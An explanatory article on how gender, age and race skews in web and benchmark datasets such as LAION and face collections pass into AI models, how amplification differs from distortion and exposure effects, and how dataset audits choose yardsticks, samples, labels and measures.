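# How Social Bias in Web Datasets Reaches AI Models, and When Models Amplify It

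## Web datasets, social bias and three meanings of "amplification"

A web dataset is a collection of images, text or both that software gathers from public web pages and developers use to train AI models. A benchmark dataset is a fixed collection that researchers use to test and compare models. The two overlap because many benchmarks contain pictures from the web, and developers have since trained models on those benchmarks.

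Pictures on the web show some groups more often than others, out of proportion to how people live and work, and tie some jobs, moods and ages more closely to one group. Models can learn these imbalances, and people call the result "bias" at every stage, from the web page to the finished product. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) calls the word overloaded. In statistics, a method is biased to the degree that it gives a distorted picture of something real, as a survey held only in workplaces does by missing the unemployed. For a dataset, "skew" is more exact, meaning a difference between how the dataset shows a group and a stated yardstick, such as equal shares or the census.

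### The datasets that recur

Many of the largest collections start from Common Crawl, an organisation that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot about once a month. LAION, a German non-profit, built its image collections from those snapshots. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes how the team searched the archived pages for images with alt text, the short description that a page can attach to an image, and treated that text as the caption. The team then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a caption match, to discard poor matches. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), this filter removed about 90% of the candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs. LAION released a cleaned version of about 5.5 billion pairs in 2024, after links to suspected child sexual abuse material were found in the collection.

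LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller release, has about 400 million image-text pairs. LAION distributes web addresses rather than images, so the contents of each copy depend on when someone downloaded it. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used a copy collected in September 2022 that recovered about 91% of the original. Developers train language models on Wikipedia articles, and researchers have paired Wikipedia's images with the surrounding text.

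The older benchmarks are far smaller. ImageNet lists web images for each concept in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Its makers later removed 2,702 concepts describing kinds of people because those concepts might cause undesirable behavior in models. Only three of the 1,000 categories in its best-known benchmark describe people, although its makers acknowledge that many bystanders appear in the photographs.

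Three collections consist of faces. Labeled Faces in the Wild, from 2008, has about 13,000 news photographs, and researchers use it to test whether software can tell that two pictures show the same person. According to its home page, it has very few children, no babies, very few people over 80 and relatively few women. IMDb-Wiki has photographs of celebrities from the film database IMDb and from Wikipedia, with true ages from public biographies and dated photographs. UTKFace, from 2017, has more than 20,000 faces from across the web, labeled by age and gender. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compared the ages of women and men in all three.

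### How a skew gets into a model

Suppose that 75 of every 100 doctors in a web dataset are men. The word "doctor" then co-occurs with (appears alongside) signs of maleness more often than signs of femaleness. Researchers can count these co-occurrences directly in text. *How far can bias go?* (2024) did so for Dolma, a public corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), by drawing 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and looking for gendered words in the same sentence as the job title.

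A language model learns by predicting the next word. Given a fragment such as "The doctor said that", it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose "he" follows 75 times in 100 and "she" 25 times. A model that gives "he" a probability of 0.75 and "she" 0.25 has an average penalty of 0.56. The average penalty is higher if the model splits the probability evenly (0.69) or gives "he" 0.9 and "she" 0.1 (0.65). Training therefore pushes the model toward the proportions in the text, not toward an even split or an exaggerated one.

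A chatbot has also gone through post-training, the later stages that teach it to follow instructions and behave as its makers want, which can greatly change how it writes about gender. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked successive versions of OLMo 3, a fully open model, to write about workers in 15 occupations without stating their gender. By the last stage, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 3.14 times those of the version before post-training. Except in the most male-dominated jobs, the model chose women more often than their share of the US workforce would predict. The version before post-training already tended to do this for nearly all of 84 candidate occupations. The instruction examples do not explain the later shift, since female words outnumbered male ones in them by only 7.7% and mentions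 of the 15 occupations were mostly male. The "doctor" example therefore describes a pressure during the first stage of training but does not predict what a finished product will write.

CLIP learns to match pictures with captions instead of guessing the next word. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, another turns a caption into a list of the same length, and the score for a pairing measures how closely the two lists align. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs, scores every picture against every caption, and adjusts both networks so that the N true pairings score higher and the N² − N false ones score lower. When most pictures captioned with the word "doctor" show men, training makes captions with that word score higher with men's faces, as well as with white coats and stethoscopes.

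Theory gives the end point of this process. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) states that the ideal score for an image and a caption is, up to a constant,

ln [ p(image, caption) / ( p(image) × p(caption) ) ]

which is the logarithm of how many times more often the two occur together than chance would produce. Take 1,000 captioned pictures, half of men and half of women, and let 100 of the captions read "doctor", 75 of them under pictures of men. Chance would put 50 men and 50 women under that caption, so the ratio is 1.5 for men and 0.5 for women. If the pictures differed in nothing but gender, the ideal score for "doctor" would be ln 3, or about 1.1, higher for a man's picture than for a woman's. A real CLIP model can only approximate this. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) cites a proof that lists of limited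 length cannot reproduce the ideal scores exactly once the pattern of co-occurrence becomes complex enough.

The approximation is close enough to show up in tests. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, generated 200,000 pictures that each combined a familiar object with a second thing, and asked a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to name the object. Accuracy rose with how strongly the words for the two things co-occurred in the captions (a correlation of 0.97). It was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of pictures with the most strongly linked pairs than for the 5% with the weakest. The gap was only slightly smaller in larger models. The pictures mostly showed objects, not people, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is for gender.

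A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, learns which pictures go with a prompt by removing noise. In training, the program adds random noise to a picture, and the network estimates that noise using the caption as a clue. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and subtracts the network's estimate step by step, with the user's prompt in place of the caption. In the early steps, the network has almost nothing but the prompt to go by, so its estimate leans toward what training pictures with similar captions have in common. A network that fitted its data perfectly would show men in about 75 of every 100 pictures for "a photo of a doctor".

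Social bias can reach Stable Diffusion through CLIP as well as through its training pairs. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, point out that the model uses CLIP's text network to process prompts. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so they could not separate that network's share of the skew from LAION's. CLIP may also add bias through LAION's filter, which discards image-caption pairs whose CLIP score falls below a fixed cut-off. If CLIP scores "doctor" higher for images of men, the filter will remove a larger share of the female doctors before training starts.

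### Three kinds of dataset skew

The "doctor" example links a group to a trait, which *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) calls stereotypical bias. The paper distinguishes this from representational bias, where groups have unequal shares of the dataset, and from intersectional bias, where two group attributes, such as age and gender, are associated with each other. All three appeared in its sample of about 80,000 faces from LAION-5B. Most of the faces were male, angry expressions were disproportionately associated with men and happy ones with women, and women were over-represented at younger ages and men at older ones.

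Fixing one of these can easily leave another untouched. A dataset of 1,000 faces could contain 500 women and 500 men, with 400 of the women but only 250 of the men under 40. Despite the equal numbers, a model trained on these faces would still learn to associate women with youth. The dataset has an age-gender skew relative to a population in which women and men have the same age distribution.

Such counts usually use perceived gender and perceived age, which a human coder or a classifier judges from appearance. Dehdashtian and colleagues note that the people pictured have rarely supplied these labels themselves. This is a problem when studying gender and age together, because the images in a dataset can make women look younger than they are.

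### Amplification, distortion and exposure effect

A model that fits its data reproduces the skew in that data. Amplification means that the model's output is more skewed than its training data. Distortion is a difference between a dataset or an output and the real population, regardless of what the training data looked like. An exposure effect is a change in people's beliefs or choices after they see skewed content.

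| What someone counts or asks | Women |
|---|---|
| Working doctors in the country | 50% |
| Doctors in the training pictures | 40% |
| Doctors in the model's pictures | 25% |
| Average guess about working doctors, from people who saw unrelated pictures | 45% |
| Average guess about working doctors, from people who saw the model's pictures | 38% |

The training pictures distort reality by 10 percentage points and the model's pictures distort it by 25. Amplification is the 15-point drop from 40% in the training pictures to 25% in the model's. The exposure effect is the 7-point difference between the two groups of people. If women were instead 25% of the doctors in the training pictures, there would be no amplification, because the share in the model's output would match the share in its data. The output would still distort reality by 25 points, and viewers would see the same pictures.

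Amplification and distortion can even move in opposite directions. Seshadri and colleagues give the case of "engineer": women appeared in 25% of the training images and in 10% of those that Stable Diffusion generated. Women hold about 16% of US engineering jobs, according to the labour statistics that Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, use. By the first comparison the model made the skew much worse. By the second, its output was 6 points away from the workforce and the training data was 9 points away, on the other side. (Seshadri and colleagues go on to trace the drop from 25% to captions that state the person's gender, which their prompts did not do.)

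Much of the disagreement about whether AI "amplifies" bias comes from using the word for different things. Seshadri and colleagues compare output with training data, and say that comparing it with real-world statistics answers a different question. Gupta and Brown report an "amplification gap", but they calculate it by subtracting women's share of the US workforce from their share of the generated images, which makes it distortion. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) also measures "bias amplification" against the US workforce. Guilbeault and colleagues use "amplify" both for the gap between Google Images and the census, which is distortion, and for the change in people's beliefs after they search for images, which is an exposure effect. They also use it for ChatGPT, although they compared its résumés for women and men with each other, not with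 training data.

The choice of word matters because each meaning requires different evidence. Anyone with a census table can check a commercial product for distortion. Measuring amplification requires access to the training data, which OpenAI has not published for ChatGPT. Showing an exposure effect requires an experiment on people, with a comparison group who saw something else. That effect can occur whether or not a model produced what people saw.

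### The claim about "contaminated" datasets

In an October 2025 *Nature* article, Guilbeault and colleagues argue that online images, videos and text show women as younger than men, although US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. They add that many of the collections they examined serve as "canonical training and benchmark datasets" for AI, and that "algorithmic bias typically arises from contaminated training data". Together, these statements amount to the claim that standard datasets contain an age-gender skew and pass it on to AI systems. The article does not trace the skew from a particular dataset to a particular model, and it leaves the causal mechanisms to future research.

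The claim raises four questions, and a yes to one does not settle the next:

- Is the skew there, in the datasets that developers actually train on, and by what yardstick?
- Do models enlarge it, or do they copy or even shrink it?
- Is the data the cause, as opposed to post-training, a borrowed component such as CLIP's text network, or the wording of the prompt?
- If developers change the data, does the output change with it?

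## How to audit a dataset: yardstick, sample, labels and measures

To find out whether a dataset is skewed, an auditor chooses a yardstick, draws a sample, labels the people in it and calculates a measure. Each step can introduce errors, and a precise figure at one step doesn't rule out a large error at another.

### The yardstick

Suppose that women make up 30% of the people pictured as beekeepers in a web dataset. Whether that is too few depends on the comparison (all the figures are invented):

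| Yardstick | Women by that yardstick | Verdict on the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 20 points too few |
| All adults in the country | 51% | 21 points too few |
| Beekeepers in country A | 20% | 10 points too many |
| Beekeepers in country B | 30% | no skew |

Equal shares need no outside data, and they suit a developer who wants a model to favor neither gender when a prompt names none. They make little sense for age, since nobody expects a dataset to include as many toddlers as people in their thirties. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, therefore tested two collections of faces against a 50/50 split for gender but against world population figures for age and skin type. This is reasonable, but a failed gender test, unlike a failed age test, shows that a collection differs from an ideal rather than from the actual population.

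Workforce figures are the natural yardstick for distortion in pictures of jobs. But they reflect whatever keeps women out of a trade, so a dataset can match them perfectly and still teach a model to associate beekeeping with men. They also cover only one country, while web pictures come from many.

The whole population is a suitable yardstick for pictures unrelated to work, such as a general collection of faces. Using it instead of the workforce can change the result for age as well as gender. Women live longer than men, so the average woman in a population is older than the average man, even where working women and men have the same average age.

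Known facts about the people shown are hard to get, because most people in web pictures are anonymous. But these facts can separate the effect of who is pictured from the effect of how coders judge them, which the other yardsticks mix together. Suppose female and male beekeepers have the same average age, but coders judge the pictured women to be 34 on average and the men 44. Relative to the men, the women look ten years too young. If biographies show that the pictured women are really 40 on average and the men 44, four of the ten years come from which people websites chose to picture. The other six come from how old the women look in the photographs, or from the coders' mistakes.

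Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, reviewed research on image generators and found that automated audits often use equal shares as their yardstick without justifying the choice well. Most of the work they reviewed also sets no tolerance, meaning how far a result may differ from the yardstick before it counts as a failure. One audit they cite allowed 5% either side of US workforce figures, and only 8 of 43 occupations passed. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues treat balance as desirable in their LAION-5B audit, but they list this as a limitation because no single mix of people suits every purpose.

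### The sample

Nobody can label billions of pictures by hand, and even automatic labeling at that scale is expensive. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues drew 1,004,277 web addresses from LAION-5B, about 0.02% of the dataset, split evenly between its English and multilingual parts. They retrieved 464,161 images, or 46%, and compared each file's digital fingerprint with the dataset's records. They then ran a face detector on the images and discarded faces smaller than 48 by 48 pixels, which left 79,902 faces.

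The English part supplied 37,331 of these faces. For a share near one half, where chance matters most, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.25 / 37,331) ≈ 0.0051

or about 0.51 percentage points. If 57% of the sampled faces are male, the share in the pool that the sample came from is very probably between 56.5% and 57.5%.

That margin covers only random sampling error. It is calculated as if every label were correct and each face were drawn independently, even though one photograph of a football team can add eleven men at once.

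It also does not cover the pictures that the team could not retrieve. Suppose that 60% of the faces behind working links are male, but only 50% of those behind dead links. With 46% of the links working, the true share is 0.46 × 60 + 0.54 × 50, or about 55%. The audit would be off by more than 5 points, ten times its stated margin, and a bigger sample of working links would not help. This error does not matter to someone who downloads LAION-5B now, because the surviving pictures are the dataset. It can matter when studying a model from 2022, which was trained on many pictures that have since disappeared.

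Girrbach and colleagues avoided sampling error by labeling every person their software could find in their 2022 copy of LAION-400M, but their figures still depend on that software. It drew about 277 million boxes around people, and the team dropped those with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left about 200 million. They chose that cut-off by shrinking 1,286 human-labeled pictures. At 30 pixels, a model still matched the human gender labels 90% of the time.

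One person checked the boxes on 200 images. The boxes were right on 82.5% of the images, 10% had a box around something that was not a person, and 7.5% had a person without a box. A detector that missed women more often than men would create a skew by itself. Girrbach and colleagues tested for this on two collections with human labels and found small differences in opposite directions.

### The labels

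For gender, Girrbach and colleagues asked three vision-language models (chatbot-style models that accept pictures) to label each of 3 million of the boxes "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". They shuffled the order of the options because such models can favor an option because of its position in the list. They then picked 100,000 boxes, 25,000 per label, on which all three models agreed, though for "mixed" they had to accept some on which only two did. They trained a smaller classifier on 80% of these and used it to label all 200 million boxes.

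The classifier was right on 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing. This figure is optimistic because the test boxes came almost entirely from the easy cases, the 73% on which all three models had agreed. The classifier matched the human labels in two outside collections 95% and 90% of the time. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the lower figure to errors in that collection's labels.

Race was harder to label. The team searched the captions for country names and related words, took a million boxes for each of seven groups, and kept a box only if all three models chose the group that the caption suggested. They kept 33.5% of the boxes for "Black" but only 2.7% for "Latino". The classifier therefore learned "Latino" from the few people whose appearance led all three models to choose that label. It scored about 87% on its test boxes, and it labeled more than half of the boxes in the full dataset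 "unclear".

Two people then labeled 648 images by hand. To compare labels, researchers use kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 80 of 100 faces, and each labels half of the faces female, chance alone would give 50 matches. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.6. If each coder instead labels 90 faces male, they could still agree on 80, all labeled male, and never label the same face female. The agreement rate is still 80%, but chance would now give 82 matches, so kappa falls to −0.11.

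For race, kappa averaged 0.638 between the classifier and a human coder and was 0.654 between the two coders, so the classifier agreed with a coder almost as well as the other coder did. That is about the most one can expect, but it does not make the labels correct, because nobody asked the people in the pictures how they identify. Human checking also cannot settle fine differences between racial groups, since coders often disagree. For gender, the classifier and the coders always agreed when both chose male or female. They differed on people who were mostly hidden, where the classifier sometimes assigned a gender from clothing and the coders chose "unclear".

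### When two classifiers disagree

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues ran two ready-made tools, FairFace and DeepFace, on the same LAION-5B faces. FairFace labeled 57 to 61% of the faces male, depending on the part of the dataset, while DeepFace labeled more than 70% of them male. The gap is at least 9 points, which is over 17 times the margin of error.

The published gender accuracy figures, 94% for FairFace and 97.4% for DeepFace, do not explain it, because they come from different collections. DeepFace's comes from the celebrity photographs of IMDb-Wiki. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) offers a better clue, because it tested both tools on faces generated by two versions of Stable Diffusion. DeepFace labeled at least 98.5% of the men correctly, but only 32.5% of the Black women from one version and 58.5% from the other. FairFace labeled at least 95.5% of the women in every racial group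 correctly.

Labeling mistakes skew the totals when most of them are in the same direction. If 57% of the faces in a dataset are men's, and a tool labels every man correctly but labels 30% of women as men, it will report 57 + 0.3 × 43, or about 70% men. An auditor who knows the error rate for each group can recover the true share by calculating (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), which is about 57%. This only works if the error rates were measured on the same kind of pictures as those in the dataset.

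Error rates vary a great deal with the pictures. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026) checked the same tools on 1,832 generated faces whose gender and race the prompt had specified. FairFace classified gender correctly 99.7% of the time, a CLIP model 99.9% and DeepFace 92.7%. The faces came only from images in which a detector had found the right number of people. Small, blurred or half-turned faces from the web are harder to classify.

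The 2018 audit *Gender Shades* found that commercial gender classifiers identified lighter-skinned men almost perfectly but misclassified more than 30% of darker-skinned women (recounted in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, 2026). The companies named in the audit later narrowed the gap substantially.

Requiring several tools to agree removes many mistakes, but not those that the tools share. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) compared three gender classifiers. Microsoft's classifier mislabeled 440 pictures of African-American men, and the other two made the same mistake on 169 of them. Requiring all three to agree would have kept those 169 wrong labels.

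### Circularity

Many of the face collections that classifiers learn from are themselves skewed. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) points out that common training sets consist of celebrities and lean toward light-skinned people. Auditing a web dataset with a classifier trained on such a set is partly circular. If most of the women in the training set were under 35, guessing low when a woman's age was hard to tell will have reduced the classifier's errors in training. The auditor may then find that women look young in a dataset with no age-gender skew.

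FairFace's makers dealt with part of this problem. According to *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (2023), they balanced its 108,501 hand-labeled training faces across seven racial groups, though not fully by gender or age. The FairFace model picks the correct age group, out of nine, only 60% of the time.

DeepFace's average age error is 4.65 years on IMDb-Wiki, but this figure doesn't show whether its estimates are too high or too low. A tool that made every woman 4.65 years too young and every man 4.65 years too old would have the same average error as one whose mistakes cancel out, yet it would produce a 9.3-year gap between women and men of the same age. An audit of age and gender needs to measure how far the estimates are too high or too low on average, separately for women and men, using faces whose true ages are known.

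Lafargue and colleagues build classifier error into the statistical test. They label some faces by hand to measure the classifier's accuracy, then replace a share of its labels equal to its error rate with random ones. If the classifier is 95% accurate on gender, they replace 5% of its gender labels. They repeat this many times and take the median result. When they compared the ages and skin types of women and men, this adjustment changed 88 of 126 results, and 84 of those 88 became more lenient.

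So classifier error can decide the outcome of an audit. The method simulates these errors with coin flips, which assumes they fall evenly on both sides, but DeepFace's errors are uneven. Lafargue and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparison of groups leans toward finding no difference.

### Perceived identity and fixed categories

All these labels record perceived gender, age and race. They suit a study of what a model can learn, because coders judge from the same pixels the model is trained on, but they are less suited to comparison with the census, where people report their own gender and race. A few smaller collections include participants' self-reported labels, but LAION does not.

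The categories also limit the findings. An audit with only two gender categories cannot show that non-binary people are missing. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge this and add that appearance is a poor guide to non-binary identity. Their race categories follow earlier datasets and mix skin color ("Black"), geography ("East Asian") and ethnicity ("Latino"). For their caption search, they also had to assign countries to regions. They moved Iran from South Asia to the Middle East, left out Afghanistan, and describe such choices as subjective.

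### The measures

Take an invented dataset in which 40% of the faces are women, 35% are aged 20 to 29, and 19% are both.

The simplest measure is a group's share of the dataset, such as 40% women, which an auditor can compare with a yardstick. For more than two groups, *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* recommends the "effective number" of groups, which is the number of equal-sized groups that would be just as diverse. A dataset split 45%, 45% and 10% has three groups but an effective number of about 2.6.

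Relative change compares a group's share in one part of the dataset with its share overall. Women make up 54% (0.19 / 0.35) of the people in their twenties and 40% of everyone, a relative increase of 36%. Girrbach and colleagues use this measure for pictures whose captions contain words about crime. It is easy to read, but its maximum depends on the group's overall share. A group that makes up 40% of the dataset can rise by at most 150%, while one that makes up 2% can rise by up to 4,900%.

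Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance, on the same logarithmic scale as the ideal CLIP score. If gender and age were unrelated, 0.40 × 0.35, or 14%, of the faces would be women in their twenties. The actual share is 19%, so the PMI is ln(0.19 / 0.14), or about 0.31. Twice the chance rate and half the chance rate are equally far from zero, but a combination that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity. Researchers often use a normalized version that runs from −1 to 1.

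Ducher's Z, which Dominguez-Catena and colleagues use, divides the departure from chance by the largest departure that the group sizes allow. At most 35% of the faces could be women in their twenties, if everyone of that age were a woman. So

Z = (0.19 − 0.14) / (0.35 − 0.14) ≈ 0.24

The association is about a quarter of the way from none to the strongest possible. For a combination rarer than chance, the denominator is the distance from chance down to the lowest possible share, so Z runs from −1 to 1. Men in their twenties make up 16% of this dataset, compared with the 21% expected by chance, so their Z is −0.24.

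Normalized PMI and Z usually rank associations in the same order, but Z is easier to read for small groups. *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* describes a facial expression dataset with no disgusted faces of people over 70 and very few frightened ones. For this age group, normalized PMI was −1 for disgust and only −0.22 for fear, while Z was −1 and −0.9.

Z still becomes unreliable when a group is tiny, so Dominguez-Catena and colleagues left out groups that made up less than 1% of the dataset. They also resampled the faces in their sample 1,000 times to see how much Z varied. For men and angry expressions, Z was 0.42, with a range of 0.40 to 0.43. Like the margin of error, that range doesn't account for errors in the labels.

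PMI and Z have a built-in yardstick, which is that the two traits are unrelated within the dataset. So a collection that pictured the nursing workforce exactly as it is would still show a positive Z for women and nursing. These measures also cannot replace group shares. *Biased Heritage* (2025) added known skews to face data and found that the association measures did not change when only the sizes of the groups did.

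### Signs of a faulty audit

Some faults are visible in the write-up, before anyone repeats the work:

- The yardstick is missing, or it changes from one result to the next without a reason.
- The only uncertainty reported is the margin of error from sampling.
- The accuracy of the labels comes from the toolmaker's own test and not from the pictures in the audit.
- Accuracy appears as one overall figure, with no separate figures for women and men or for racial groups.
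- Pictures labeled "unclear" drop out of the total. In LAION-400M, White people are about 28% of all the boxes but more than 56% of those with a race label.

Gupta and Brown acknowledge that they checked few of their labels. They used DeepFace to label 8,100 generated pictures, and one of them checked its labels for 50 of the pictures and agreed with 48. That result is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 86% to 99%, and 50 pictures are too few to reveal errors in any single occupation.

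The main result still holds, although the size of the skew is less certain than its direction. DeepFace labeled 76.4% of the people male, against a yardstick of 50%. If the true share were 50%, DeepFace would have had to label more than half of the women as men, and the check would have found about 13 mismatches instead of 2.

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning more thoroughly to eight image generators, with five checks that include whether error rates differ between groups and whether a second wording of the prompts gives the same result. Labeling errors could explain the paper's finding on race only if FairFace labeled a large proportion of non-White faces as White. This argument is fairly safe with FairFace, whose errors have been small in tests on generated faces. It would be weaker with DeepFace, which has made one-sided errors that large.

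## Checking the claim that standard datasets show women as younger than men

Guilbeault and colleagues hired people to label faces from Google Images and Wikipedia, and also compared the ages of women and men in seven face collections that other teams had built. The women were younger in all seven. But the gaps are measured in several units, some ages are estimates, and some collections show the same people.

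### The pictures from Google and Wikipedia

The search terms came from WordNet, which contains 3,495 categories of people, from "physicist" to "neighbour". In August 2020, ten servers in New York City searched Google Images for each category, using new accounts with no search history, and saved the top 100 or so results. They then added "female" and "male" to the 2,960 categories that don't already specify a gender (unlike "aunt") and searched again. For Wikipedia, the team used a public dataset that links the encyclopedia's pictures to the surrounding text, and found usable faces for 1,251 categories.

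Software cropped the faces, and 6,392 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, labeled them. Three workers judged each face, and the majority answer became its gender label. Workers chose "non-binary" in about 2% of cases, and the main analysis excludes those labels. For age, each worker picked one of seven bands: 0–11, 12–17, 18–24, 25–34, 35–54, 55–74 or 75 and over. The researchers numbered the bands from 1 to 7 and averaged the three answers.

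In the plain searches, women averaged 0.37 of an age band below men. The bands have different widths, so the gap in years depends on age. The midpoint of the 25–34 band is 8.5 years above the midpoint of the band below it, and the next two steps between midpoints are 15 and 20 years. So 0.37 of a band is about 3 years for people in their twenties, between 5 and 6 years around age 35, and more than 7 years in late middle age.

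The plain searches could show an age gap even if the women and men in every category were equally old, for example if women appeared mostly under "student" and men mostly under "judge". The gendered searches largely rule this out because they return women and men for the same list of words, and the gap there was still 0.29. On Wikipedia it was 0.71. The Google result also held when the team repeated the collection from six cities around the world, and when it accounted for the number of faces in a picture, digital avatars, and pictures that appeared in several searches.

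### The gaps side by side

| Collection | Images compared | Where the ages came from | How much younger the women were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, plain searches | 161,484 | Human coders | 0.37 of a band (seven bands) |
| Google, gendered searches | 495,551 | Human coders | 0.29 of a band (seven bands) |
| Wikipedia, by category | 14,709 | Human coders | 0.71 of a band (seven bands) |
| IMDb celebrities | 451,562 | Birth date and photo date | 6.5 years |
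| Wikipedia celebrities | 57,972 | Birth date and photo date | 3.27 years |
| Google celebrities (Cross-Age Celebrity Dataset) | 149,889 | Birth date and photo date | 5.35 years |
| UTKFace, from across the web | 24,106 | Software, checked by a person | 5.12 years |
| Adience, from Flickr | 17,492 | People, by hand | 0.18 of a band (eight bands) |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild, from news sites | 13,143 | Classifier | 0.84, no unit given |
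| YouTube Faces, celebrities | 3,645 | Classifier | 0.87, no unit given |
| CelebV-HQ, celebrities on YouTube | 35,666 | A young/old label | 33% of women and 20% of men coded young |

Only four of these gaps are in years, so a bigger number in the last column doesn't always mean a bigger gap. The charts for Labeled Faces in the Wild and YouTube Faces have five age classes, from baby to senior, so 0.84 and 0.87 are probably fractions of an age class.

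That reading is hard to reconcile with the pictures. *Labeled Faces in the Wild* has no babies and very few children, so nearly everyone in it should be a teenager, an adult or a senior. If the classifier had called every woman an adult, a gap of 0.84 would require it to call 84% of the men seniors. Either it made large mistakes about adults, or the class names do not mean what they seem to. These two rows support the direction of the claim, but their gaps can't be converted into years of age.

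### Which ages are known

In the main text, Guilbeault and colleagues attribute the UTKFace ages to computer vision software. In the figure caption, they reverse UTKFace and the Google celebrities, apparently by mistake, listing UTKFace among the collections with true ages and the Google celebrities among those with automated ones. AICIP, the group that released UTKFace, states that an algorithm called DEX estimated the ages and that a person double-checked them. UTKFace's gap of 5.12 years is therefore a gap in estimated age.

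It is also not independent of the IMDb result. Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool (*IMDB-WIKI*) trained DEX on their own celebrity photographs from IMDb and Wikipedia, the same ones in which women are several years younger than men. They evened out the ages before training so that the network would see young and old faces equally often, but this doesn't even out the numbers of women and men at each age.

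A hypothetical example shows how the gap could carry over into age estimates. Suppose women are 60% of the 25-year-olds in the training pictures and 30% of the 55-year-olds, with equal numbers of faces at the two ages. DEX assigns a probability to every possible age and reports the weighted average. If a blurred picture could show someone of either age, a network that has learned these proportions will give a woman a 67% chance of being 25 and a man a 36% chance. It will report her age as 35 and his as 44. A person checking the labels would notice an elderly woman labeled as 30, but probably not a 41-year-old woman labeled as 36.

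The three celebrity collections provide the real evidence on known ages, because make-up, lighting and coders' assumptions cannot change the result. Rothe and colleagues warn that they can't vouch for the ages they calculated, since some dates are wrong and many pictures are stills from films that took a long time to make. Such errors make individual ages less accurate, but they would not make women appear younger than men unless they affected women and men differently. The dates in the Google celebrity collection are less reliable because its makers searched for a name and a year together, such as "Emma Watson 2004", which can return a picture from another year.

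The number of pictures makes these results look more certain than they are. The 149,889 Google celebrity pictures show at most 1,825 people, or about 82 pictures each, but the statistical test treats every picture as a separate observation. If the celebrities' ages have a standard deviation of 12 years, counting each person once gives a gap of 5.35 years with a margin of error of about 1.1 years, which is still clearly above zero.

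Some of the collections also share people. The YouTube Faces videos show people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, and the IMDb and Wikipedia photographs show many of the same celebrities. So the eleven rows in the table provide perhaps six or seven separate pieces of evidence, and most of the reused collections show famous people.

### Adience, a collection of ordinary snapshots

Adience is the clearest exception. Its photographs come from about 200 public Flickr albums that iPhones had filled automatically, before the owners could sort out the bad ones. Eidinger, Enbar and Hassner, in *Age and Gender Estimation of Unfiltered Faces*, describe labeling all the images by hand, using tags and other photos in the same album as clues. (Guilbeault and colleagues attribute these labels to software too, at least in their main text.)

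Eidinger and colleagues also published the number of female and male faces in each of their eight age bands. From these counts, the average female face is 0.15 of a band younger than the average male one, close to the published 0.18. Much of the difference arises because the albums contain more pictures of girls than of boys. About 48% of the female faces are aged 20 or under, compared with 43% of the male ones. If we assign each face the middle age of its band, and 70 in the open-ended top band, the average gap is about 1.7 years overall and about 0.7 years among people aged 25 and over.

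Adience shows 2,284 people, and counting each person once gives a margin of error of about 0.16 of an age band, roughly the size of the gap. So the one collection of everyday, unselected photographs shows little or no difference between adult women and men. This fits the idea that the skew comes from how people choose pictures for publication, not from how cameras record women's faces or how coders label them. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from one collection of 200 albums whose owners were all iPhone users who had agreed to share their photos.

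### The comparison with the census

Guilbeault and colleagues report no clear difference between the age distributions of women and men in the US workforce since 2009. They also find that occupations with a higher share of women do not have younger workers. The correlation between an occupation's share of women and its median age was −0.02 in 2012 and −0.05 in 2023, and it was not statistically significant in any year from 2011 to 2023. This correlation does not show whether the women within an occupation are younger than the men.

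To compare pictures with workers more directly, the researchers matched 867 of their categories to occupations in official US statistics. They found no table that gives workers' ages by gender for each occupation, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the median ages of women and men in five broad industries for 2019 to 2023. The researchers therefore averaged the perceived ages in the Google pictures by occupation and then by industry.

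| Industry | Older group in official figures | Older group in Google Images |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Women, every year | Men |
| Service | Women, every year | Men |
| Production and transportation | Women, every year | Men |
| Natural resources and construction | Women in two years | Men |
| Management | No year reported with women older | Men |

The correlation between Google's ages and the official ones was only 0.13, which means the two measures share less than 2% of their variation (0.13 squared). In sales, natural resources and management, the age gap between women and men was wider in the pictures than in any year of the official data. In the other two industries, the gap in the pictures was not always wider, but it ran in the opposite direction.

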